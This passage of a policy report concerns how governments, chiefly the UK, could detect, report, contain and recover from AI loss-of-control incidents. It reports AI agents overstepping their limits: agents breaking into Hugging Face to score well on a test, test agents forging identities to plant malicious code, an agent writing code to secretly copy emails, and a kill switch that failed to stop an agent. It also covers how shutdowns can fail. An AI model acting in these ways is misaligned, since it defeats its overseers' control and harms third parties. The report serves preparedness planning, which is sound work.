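In the United States, states have acted first. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. A developer that sells the same model everywhere may therefore have to report the same incident to several authorities that define incidents differently.

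| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A national regulator, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally August 2026, probably December 2027 in practice |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the largest models | AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk to life | January 2026 |
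| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state government | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The main weakness of the European and Californian laws is that most of their reporting triggers require harm to have already happened. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53 even the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to harm such as injury. The developer may never learn of that harm, because it happens on somebody else's systems. The one clear exception in SB 53 is for a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

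SB 53 also sets a very high threshold for some harms, of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach that distressed 10,000 people would fall below it. Under the EU's wording, by contrast, a developer is supposed to recognise "serious harm to a person's health" or an infringement of fundamental rights, but has no measurable test for either.

Reporting deadlines also make a large difference. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken control of an internal service. If the company had treated this as reportable, perhaps under SB 53's deception trigger, a 24-hour rule like Apollo's would have required a report by 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have run out on 8 July, three days before the attack, and California's ordinary 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after Hugging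 Face had cut off the agents.

### How serious is it?

The NCSC sorts cyber incidents into six categories, mainly by who is harmed and how badly. Category 1 is a national cyber emergency, such as sustained disruption to essential services with severe economic consequences or loss of life. Ministers are brought in through COBR. Category 6 includes attacks on individuals, which mostly call for advice or a local police response. In its 2025 annual review, the NCSC rated 204 of the 429 incidents it handled as nationally significant, which means they were in the top three categories. The share is high partly because smaller incidents often do not need the NCSC's help.

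This scale works well for judging how much help a victim needs, but it is less suited to a dangerous AI failure that happens to do little damage. Gomez and colleagues designed a set of questions for AI incidents, to decide whether countries need to work together on one:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Is it outside the system's scope, for example because existing rules exclude military uses?
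3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's control, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, officials escalate immediately, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.
4. Does the event share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, officials assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it in the top two of five levels of severity?
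6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If this was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The answers determine whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. When Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten recorded incidents, they would have escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Another concerned OpenAI, which allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI did not cause the shooting, so the case failed the first question. A government would still want that warning, which is a good reason to give companies another way to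 report dangerous users.

The fourth question is the most useful addition, because many small harms can add up to a large one. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. Each image might rate only 2 or 3 out of 5, so an official who judged them one at a time would never escalate the case. EU financial regulation already avoids this mistake by making banks treat computer failures with the same cause as one incident.

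Some harms never form a single event. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Officials would make the word "emergency" meaningless if they always applied it to this situation, but they would miss a serious problem if they never did. Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring such harms the way banks monitor fraud, where some loss is normal and only an unusual rise triggers an alarm. Companies would need to agree on what to measure and publish figures regularly instead of in occasional research papers. Response plans could then cover some slow-building harms that they usually leave out.

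The evidence for these questions is limited. The same team wrote and tested them, on ten incidents, and accepts that other assessors might have judged differently. Neither of the two cases of accumulated harm was severe enough in any single category to be escalated. The team still escalated both by treating many small harms as one large one, which is sensible but depends on the assessor's judgment.

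The 2026 incidents would probably rank differently on the NCSC's scale than on these questions. The table is a rough attempt to apply both, as if the victims had been British.

| Case | NCSC scale | Gomez and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Fairly low, because one company suffered limited harm | Escalate, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents |
| Medicare portal | Uncertain until investigators know what the agent did, but potentially high | Escalate, for the same reason |
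| PHP flaws | High, because many essential services were at risk | Possibly discard, because AI found the flaws but did not cause them |

A government would therefore need to use both the NCSC's categories and the AI questions to judge how many people need help today and whether the same failure could do much more damage next time.

### What near-miss reporting adds

Other dangerous industries report failures that hurt nobody. Ortega cites a nuclear plant in Connecticut that had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a backup containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. International aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses.

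One reason to require reports of near misses is that they give an agency more cases to learn from. If only one serious failure in 50 causes harm, an agency that hears only about harmful failures misses the other 49. Near misses also give officials practice.

One of the ten test cases shows what such a report might contain. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million of the access tokens that programs use to log in. The actual harm was rated 2 or 3 out of 5, but a criminal could have caused harm rated 4 or 5, so the case qualified for an alert.

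Near-miss reporting is hard to combine with punishment, because a company has little reason to volunteer a report that prosecutors or claimants could use against it. One compromise would be to stop courts from using the report itself but keep the company liable for anything investigators prove independently.

### Too many reports, too few, or nobody able to act

Companies that fear a penalty for staying silent may report everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gets 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 matter. Its officials flag 9 of those, but also 5% of the others. They would send investigators about 59 reports, of which about 50 would be false alarms. If clearer rules cut the unimportant reports from 990 to 200, the same officials would send on about 19, and nearly half would matter. A narrow definition of a reportable incident can therefore help officials respond faster,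 provided it still covers the near misses that matter most.

At first, the government is more likely to receive too few reports than too many, because existing laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred and developers decide whether an event qualifies. Protecting employees who report concerns would help, as would giving outsiders the right to report directly to officials. Officials could then compare what companies tell them with what victims and researchers have seen.

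Confidentiality also makes companies cautious about reporting. A full report might contain a working jailbreak, details of an unfixed flaw or information about making a weapon, and a government database of such reports would be an obvious target for spies. Much of this risk is avoidable, because the people who need to act in the first few hours rarely need the technical details. Ortega's short form leaves most of them out, and the agency can collect them later through a more secure channel.

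The hardest problem is that a report may reach people who cannot act on it. Ortega leaves open whether a government agency would have the technical skill to investigate a model. California's emergency office is used to wildfires and earthquakes, so it would probably have to find that expertise elsewhere. The European Union has told the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the usual budget process. When a national regulator asks the AI Office to act against a system it supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is reasonable when the regulator is seeking a fine, but far too slow when an AI agent is breaking into computers.

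Incident reports made to authorities in California or Brussels do not automatically reach the UK government. The UK would need agreements with those authorities, or direct arrangements with the AI companies, to learn of a problem with a foreign model before it affected anyone in Britain.

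## What could be done to contain an AI incident and recover from it?

After officials judge an incident serious, somebody has to stop it from spreading. The AI system's developer, the company that supplies the computing, the service under attack, or the government may be able to do this. Their measures differ in how fast they work, how many bystanders they harm, and whether they still help once outsiders have a copy of the model.

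### Developers

A developer can block one customer, refuse one kind of request, limit a model to trusted users, withdraw it completely, or halt a test or training run. These are usually the quickest and most precise measures. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that, without strong regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile AI system before responders have to disrupt critical infrastructure.

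AISI acted about this quickly when one of its own tests went wrong. On 28 July 2026, it noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test of AI agents, and ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. Agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the test's 122 runs. One had created fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI knew that the agents were its own, whereas OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

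The side effects of containment fall on customers. Blocking one account affects almost nobody else, but withdrawing a popular model could break the software of thousands of businesses. It would also take the model away from people who were using it to defend themselves.

A shutdown can also fail without anyone noticing. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent, which the system had given the work to, continues through a separate service. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a real start-up that had to pause testing after its "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Developers therefore need an independent record of what their agents are doing, such as the logs of the systems the agents connect to.

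### Cloud companies and data centres

A cloud company can suspend a customer, disconnect particular machines, or close a whole data centre. It can do this without the developer's help, which matters if the developer is uncooperative or unknown.

The damage to bystanders grows quickly with the size of the shutdown. Gruetzemacher expects that closing two or three data centres would rarely be enough, because an AI system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many. Officials might therefore have to jump from shutting down one building to a shutdown that affects a region's banks, shops and hospitals.

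Suspending computing fails if the cloud company cannot tell which customer is responsible, or if the AI system has moved to home computers and other devices that no cloud company controls. Containment may also fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* by RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). They want governments and companies to share more information, including about who is using large amounts of computing.

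### The affected service

A hospital, water company or council can disconnect its own systems and switch to manual operation without knowing who is attacking it or with which model.

How much disruption a shutdown causes depends on the service. Taking a council website offline for an afternoon is a nuisance, but a water company that shuts down its control system needs staff to work its pumps and valves by hand. Manual operation fails if the organisation no longer has enough staff or they have forgotten how to do the work. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme version of this "slow capture", in which dependence on AI grows over years while human skills and oversight decline. An article in Eurasia Review suggests that defence programmes should have to demonstrate, under stress, that operators can continue essential functions without AI. Hospitals and energy companies could run the same test.

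Governments may not know which services to disconnect. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players advised the US president during a huge cyberattack. In the scenario, attackers had taken over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Players in all four exercises wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but they did not know which those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They fell back on the US government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which is far too broad to show which systems to disconnect first.

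Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines. In two of the exercises, others raised concerns about security and civil rights. If the government could turn off dangerous robots this way, hackers might be able to turn off safe ones too.

### Government

Governments can coordinate the other three, order them to act, and inform the public. Coordination is the most useful, because only a government is in a position to decide which services to protect first and to ask several industries to act at the same time. An order helps if a company refuses to cooperate, but it may have no force abroad, and a mistaken one could do great damage.

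Smith and colleagues found that players knew little about the social and economic effects of the emergency measures they wanted to take. The players also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought people might have to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others pointed out that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The table shows how the options change if a developer has published a model's weights.

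| Who acts | Only the developer can run the model | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can shut the model down completely | Can stop offering it, but cannot recall copies |
| Cloud company | Can cut off the developer's rented computers, if it has any | Can suspend customers known to misuse the model, but not people running it on their own machines |
| Affected service | Has to protect itself until the developer acts | Has to protect itself for as long as people use the model |
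| Government | Has one company to persuade or compel | Has to warn likely targets and trace many separate users |

### Deciding when to act

Responders also need to know when to use these measures. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and no clear threshold at which loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue is an example of what can happen without a clear threshold.

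Their plan covers detection, escalation and containment. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for recognising it. Developers would write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, while governments would consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers would also prepare fast, flexible containment measures, because firewalls and other ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough. Some of their other containment recommendations, such as protecting model weights and building a safety culture, are preventive measures.

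Later in 2025, Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, also at RAND, published *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*. According to Gruetzemacher, they argue that response planning is urgent and focus on the institutions and governance it requires. He considers Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) the most thorough and specific plan so far. It combines emergency response with preventive measures such as threat modelling, pre-deployment testing and rules on deployment.

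### Circuit-breakers and authorised escalation

Gruetzemacher's own contribution is to match the type of response to the type of incident. He defines loss of control much more narrowly than most, including only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify.

He divides the extremely damaging cases by whether the AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In an accident, the system isn't resisting them. For example, many automated systems might react to each other faster than people can follow, as in a stock-market flash crash. Separating the systems ends the problem, so he recommends circuit-breakers, which take effect automatically at a preset threshold and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall sharply, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave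 the safe range.

A hostile system that knew the threshold might stay just below it, or wait for the reset and try again. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends authorised escalation, in which people choose from a series of increasingly severe measures. Each step needs approval at a higher level and stays in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. He borrows the idea from Cold War nuclear strategy, but uses it mainly to keep the response proportionate.

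He also sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption to infrastructure they justify.

| Class | Circuit-breakers, for accidents | Escalation, for hostile systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No serious restriction of infrastructure | Automatic off switches; points where a person has to approve the next step | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1: Serious restriction | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks; denying access to computing; a coordinated international response |
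| 2: Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something worse |

Circuit-breakers seem a better place to start than escalation. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas escalation needs the kind of authorisation that governments use for national security. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is close to a circuit-breaker, though a person still makes the decision.

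One proposal is for circuit-breakers that disconnect the AI system if anything goes wrong with the breaker itself. That is sensible for a training run, but if the system helps to run a hospital, disconnecting it is safe only if the staff can manage without it.

The main difficulty is telling an accident from a hostile incident in the first hours. OpenAI's agents got round restrictions, but apparently only to score well on a test, so it is unclear whether to treat that incident as accidental or hostile. Gruetzemacher admits that he has not dealt with this problem and that the distinction between the two kinds of response is underdeveloped. His framework also leaves out detection, verification and international coordination, and nobody has tested it.

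RAND's exercises suggest that uncertainty about who is behind an attack is a serious problem. In the first half, players did not know who was behind the cyberattack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if it was China, but to get China's help locking down networks if it was a rogue AI agent, and they could not do both.

However, the players also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The same reasoning suggests that responders should start with a circuit-breaker if they have one, and check whether the system was resisting before they reset it. These steps usually lose them little more than time if they are wrong about the cause.

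### How sure should officials be before a shutdown?

Gruetzemacher says the harm that triggers a class of containment should be roughly as large as the harm the containment would do. That is a reasonable starting point, but officials also have to consider how likely it is that the threat is real and whether the containment would work.

Suppose an incident would do *H* of harm if nobody stopped it. A shutdown would itself do *S* of harm and has a probability *w* of stopping the incident. If officials think there is a probability *q* that the threat is real, the expected benefit of the shutdown is *qwH*, so it is worth ordering if *q* is greater than *S*/(*wH*).

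As an invented example, an incident would cost £100 billion and a shutdown £10 billion. If the shutdown is certain to work, officials should act when they are more than 10% sure. If it has only a 50% chance of working, they need to be more than 20% sure. If preparations such as backup power and food stocks halved the cost of a shutdown, these thresholds would fall to 5% and 10%. This supports Gruetzemacher's argument that leaders will be more willing to order drastic containment if their country can withstand it.

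The formula becomes dangerous if the feared harm is extinction, because *H* is then so large that very weak evidence would justify shutting down the power grid. A government that followed it might cause a catastrophe by responding to a false alarm. Gruetzemacher instead asks for extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level before any Class 2 measure. He accepts that officials may not reach that confidence quickly, so a shutdown might come too late.

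Where regaining control would be impossible, he wants countries to change their infrastructure beforehand so that it would be extremely costly but possible. For example, power stations could have a physical shutdown mechanism that no hacker could override, and two people could be needed to restart them. Nobody can test such controls against a superintelligence, so they do not answer Miotti's argument for a ban, but they would also help against ordinary hackers.

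### What has to be ready beforehand

RAND's advice on cyber incidents applies to most of this. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* (Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, 2022) describes planning in five steps: survey the threats, set objectives, develop possible courses of action, draft the plan, and consider what could go wrong with it. Organisations then have to practise the plan and keep it up to date. *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* (Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) recommends that governments and companies agree in advance how they will decide whether an incident is serious enough to activate a joint plan.

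Each organisation needs a named person with authority to stop a system, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable. Staff who must find a chief executive before pausing a test could lose hours. The organisation's contact list should include local officials, who may have to respond first. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players in seven games about foreign interference found serious gaps in coordination between US federal and state governments.

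Responders also need a way to reach each other if the usual networks are down. Players in one of Smith and colleagues' exercises pointed out that a rogue AI agent would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system. A printed contact list and a separate communications system would be an inexpensive start.

Legal authority is harder to arrange. In a March 2026 paper, Chatham House, a London think tank on international affairs, proposes contingency powers that take effect automatically when a crisis meets defined conditions. These would let officials demand data quickly, temporarily restrict operations and activate international channels, subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny.

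The libertarian Cato Institute worries more about abuse of emergency powers. Its *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that a company's internal warning should not be enough to trigger them without independent scrutiny. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergencies to 21 days unless the legislature agreed to more. Governors in both states had already used the powers by then.

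Independent scrutiny takes time, which may be a problem if an AI system is spreading. To act quickly but with restraint, a government could issue an initial order that expires after a day or two unless independent experts confirm the threat. In the UK, AISI would be a natural choice to provide that confirmation. Chatham House wants AI safety institutes to have a formal role in crisis response as well as research.

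Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have started to rehearse scenarios in which a rogue AI system damages services such as finance, power and water, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Axios. They have also discussed how to explain a major incident to Congress. Private rehearsals are useful, but governments do not learn from them what a company would do or what it expects from officials.

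### Three exercises with European governments

Officials can learn some of this by rehearsing together. RAND staff had run 52 AI crisis exercises across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, and have run more since.

RAND Europe developed one set of table-top exercises with AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila, and they took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer had public backing and funding from the government. After discussing what to do, the officials learned that a competitor had released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards,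 which made any influence they had over FlowGPT's developer much less useful.

Some of the officials' problems came from missing preparations:

- They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they needed to respond to it.
- They did not know how exposed their critical infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first.
- They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on its developer's account of the risks.
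- They needed other countries' help, but international negotiations were too slow.

The officials thought specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning. The NCSC's advice on the PHP flaws is a real example.

Restricting FlowGPT would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product and damaging a company it regarded as a national asset. That is a good reason to agree on thresholds before anyone knows which company will cross them. But public money also gives governments some leverage, and the officials suggested using funding and procurement contracts to get more information from developers.

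These exercises show what officials believe they lack, but not whether it would help. The designers also built some of the difficulties into the story, including the public funding and the arrival of the open-weight model. Only 17 of Smith and colleagues' 50 players were current or former officials and the rest were analysts, so they were not typical of a real crisis meeting. RAND could test the value of preparation by giving some groups a ready-made plan or a quick way to identify the attacker and comparing their decisions with those of other groups. Smith and colleagues propose similar exercises in future.

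### Incidents that cross borders

An AI incident could involve a developer in California, servers in Ireland and victims in Birmingham. Gruetzemacher notes that a country could contain a widely distributed AI system only with other countries' cooperation or by violating their sovereignty.

Chatham House argues that governments should prepare international agreements before a crisis, because during one they tend to use existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases. A US-led draft was ready years before countries were willing to adopt it, so they reached agreement faster when the politics changed.

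An AI agreement of this kind would settle its scope and main obligations in advance. It would have separate parts, so that governments could use only those that suited the crisis, and it would rely at least partly on existing bodies for enforcement. Difficult questions about who pays, how to enforce it and how much sovereignty countries give up could wait until the agreement came into force.

Leaving these questions until later makes a draft easier to agree, but they would cause the most trouble during an incident. If the UK wanted another country to shut down a data centre, the two governments would immediately have to discuss sovereignty and costs. The Kigali Amendment also had the advantage of changing a treaty that had been working for decades. AI has no equivalent treaty, and Chatham House accepts that using any draft would depend on political will at the time.

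More modest arrangements may therefore be more useful at first. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, could extend its crisis procedures to shocks caused by AI. Governments could also set up emergency lines like the one Washington and Moscow created after the Cuban missile crisis. Players in all four of Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted such a channel with China for dealing with rogue AI.

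Chatham House also proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, organised through the international network of AI safety institutes. These institutes already work together and have agreements with developers. But specialists are scarce, and in a widespread incident every country could need its own experts at home.

A good first step that does not require a treaty would be for the UK to agree with the United States and the European Union on whom to call, what evidence a request to suspend computing should contain, and how quickly each party will answer.

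### Recovery

Stopping an AI system from spreading does not remove it, so Gruetzemacher adds a step he calls threat neutralisation before recovery. If officials lift the restrictions without dealing with the cause, the incident can start again.

After an accident, it may be enough to switch off whatever let the systems influence each other. A hostile AI system would be much harder to remove, because it might have left hidden copies of itself on people's devices that could restart when conditions improved. The surest remedy would be to replace the computers and network equipment, or leave them disconnected indefinitely. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to existential.

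OpenAI learned a milder version of this lesson in July, when its agents got back on the internet three days after it repaired the service they had taken over. Someone who is not under pressure to restore a service should confirm that the cause is gone. Gruetzemacher also suggests restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" until the checks are complete.

Recovery means repairing the damage from containment as well as from the incident. Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could severely disrupt supply chains, and that the damage grows the longer neutralisation takes. Officials should therefore decide beforehand which services to restore first. A food distributor's ordering system might deserve priority over many government websites.

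He also argues that a recovery should be judged by whether it leaves a society able to govern itself and change course, as well as by its speed. For example, a government might reopen its hospitals sooner by giving one AI company permanent control of their computer systems, but it would then have fewer options in the next incident.

### Reviewing what happened

Chatham House recommends auditing preventive measures after a crisis to find out which ones worked. It would prefer an international body to do this, such as the network of AI safety institutes or the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigations into fraud and weak controls provided evidence for reform. The dispute over the origins of Covid-19 shows how badly a review can go when evidence is missing and countries do not trust each other.

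Even a smaller incident needs someone outside the company to examine its cause, though it rarely needs an international inquiry. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports a near miss that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. One of its agents wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects the cause may lie in how it trains models to resist prompt injection.

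If OpenAI is right, training meant to prevent one kind of incident helped to cause another. Outside reviewers with access to the models could test this by comparing versions with and without that training. Other developers that use similar training would need to know the result.

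## How can a government prepare for incidents it cannot predict?

A government cannot prepare every containment measure for every imaginable AI incident, so officials have to choose which to prepare. The UK mostly chooses by estimating how likely each danger is and how much harm it would do. The alternative is capability-based planning, in which officials look at many possible incidents and work out what the government would need to be able to do in most of them.

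### How the UK ranks risks

The UK's main list of dangers, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The UK Government published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026.

Each risk has a lead department, which estimates its likelihood and impact over the next two to five years, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Panels of experts then review the estimates. Planners work from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst plausible version of the risk. To define it, officials first set aside highly unlikely variations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 register.

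Ranking risks by expected loss is a sensible way to compare familiar dangers. If a flood has a 5% chance each year of doing £2 billion of damage, and a chemical accident has a 0.1% chance of doing £20 billion, the expected losses are £100 million and £20 million a year. A minister who can afford to halve only one of these risks has good reason to choose the flood. The method is less useful when nobody can estimate the probability, or when the real event differs from the scenario planners had in mind.

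### The influenza plan and Covid-19

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who draw partly on the Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report on preparedness. The pandemic that came was caused by a different virus, which people without symptoms could spread. The UK's preparations had not anticipated this, and Mengesha and colleagues say the response was ineffective as a result. In its 2025 resilience action plan, the UK Government admitted that it had not been as prepared for Covid-19 as it should have been.

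The ranking was fairly good, since a pandemic deserved to be near the top, but officials made the mistake of planning for only one version of it. Covid-19 is therefore strong evidence against relying on a single scenario, but weak evidence against estimating likelihoods. If officials had asked whether they could find infected people who felt well, they might have noticed the gap without knowing which virus was coming.

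The Cabinet Office says its pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission. The Inquiry recommended a better approach to assessing risk, and the UK Government (2025) accepted that its earlier reforms did not go far enough. Officials are now reviewing the assessment method so that it can include several scenarios for one risk, and they plan to start using the results in 2027.

Planning for several scenarios would help with AI too, but the scenarios would be harder to choose. A virus can spread in only a few ways, so planners can cover them all. Nobody has a similar list of the ways an AI system might cause an emergency.

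### Why AI is not on the list of acute risks

The risk register covers acute risks, and the UK Government puts AI in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 medium- to long-term risks in seven themes. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered a parliamentary question in February 2026 about whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. He replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which did include loss of control.

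The 2026 register has seven new risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, interference in elections and other democratic processes, and a "digital resilience failure" based on the CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024 (Defence Online, 2026). An AI system could cause several of these, but none is specifically an AI incident. The Cabinet Office's progress report, published with the register, discusses AI under longer-term challenges.

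The classification matters because lead departments have to plan for every risk in the National Security Risk Assessment. They may not plan for an AI incident outside the assessment, although existing plans would cover many of its effects. A water company needs to restore its pumps whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent. Existing plans are more likely to leave out the work that only an AI incident requires, such as finding out whose model caused it and checking that no copies are still running.

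Mengesha and colleagues blame the gap on two rules. They say the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and any risk with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Their sources date from 2018 and 2021, and the Cabinet Office now gives the time horizon as two to five years. A minister gave the same range in June, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

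The likelihood floor, if it still applies, does not explain much either. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade works out at about 1% a year, which is 1,000 times the floor. Even if his estimate is 100 times too high, the risk would still be ten times the floor.

Officials appear to have no agreed way to estimate the likelihood of an AI emergency, and experts' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. But a rough estimate may be good enough for a risk register. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes how researchers asked 64 experts to apply the UK's own method to five AI threats in Australia. They concluded that general-purpose AI posed national security risks and that existing safeguards were inadequate. The UK could do the same exercise.

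The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to treat AI only as a chronic risk. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems for about two days, an incident as acute as most cyberattacks.

### How capability-based planning works

US defence planners developed capability-based planning in the early 2000s, and Dutch flood planners and financial regulators use related methods. Mengesha and colleagues adapted capability-based planning to AI at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. They collect scenarios, list the things a government might need to do, and rate how useful each would be in each scenario.

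Their scenarios fall into four classes of threat. Within each class, they sort scenarios by three yes-or-no questions.

| Class of threat | Questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few people or organisations have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI started to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is that person or organisation authorised to use the AI in this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
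| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the use authorised? Do only a few have access? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do only a few have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers for each class, or 32 in all. The team looked for a scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe if several fitted. Their library has 28 scenarios, though one of their figures shows 29.

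The questions are there to stop planners from choosing only the scenarios that already worry them. The US government made this mistake in the 2000s, when it based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. The attack on Hugging Face shows how the questions help. Nobody intended it, few people had access to the main model, and the agents acted without human approval. A planner filling in that combination would have had to imagine something like it, even if agents breaking into another company to cheat on a test seemed too strange to rank. (The team did its work in the summer of 2026, so its library was not a prediction of the attack.)

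A capability is a pair, made up of an action and the thing the government acts on. For example, "contain" and "computing" together mean cutting off the computers that an AI system is using. The team lists 65 such pairs. It rates each pair in each scenario by three yes-or-no tests, which it calls gates, and two scales from 1 to 3:

- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
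- **Deployable:** Could a competent government use it in time without preparing beforehand?
- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?
- **Effectiveness:** Would it make a negligible, partial or major difference?
- **Externalities:** Would the harm it does to others be low, significant or severe?

### Rating one capability

The example below applies the method to the runaway copy of a model on rented servers, using invented ratings. The capability, containing computing, here means ordering a cloud company to switch off the servers.

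The rater divides the scenario into stages and bases the rating on the earliest stage at which the capability is needed, a well-intentioned government would know that it should act, and the action could reach its target.

| Stage | What has happened | Is there a need? | Would the government know to act? | Could it reach the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The model copies itself to rented servers | Yes | No | Yes |
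| Hour 12 | The developer finds out and tells officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hour 36 | The copy is still on the same company's servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hour 60 | The copy has spread to servers in three other countries | Yes | Yes | Only partly |

The capability is therefore applicable from hour 12. Switching off the servers then would end the incident, so the capability's effectiveness is rated 3. The rater judges it necessary because the cloud company might refuse to act without an order. If officials cannot tell exactly which machines the copy is using, and so have to close part of a data centre that other businesses rely on, they do significant harm to others and the rating for externalities is 2.

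The rater judges whether the capability is deployable at hour 36, the last stage before it becomes less effective or more harmful. An unprepared government would have had one day to find a legal power, draft an order and reach somebody at the company who could carry it out. That is probably too little time, so the capability fails this test and the government needs to prepare it beforehand.

A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its aims. If the raters also think the copy could eventually threaten human survival, the scenario falls into the highest of three severity levels.

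| Rule | What a capability needs to pass | Containing computing in this scenario |
|---|---|---|
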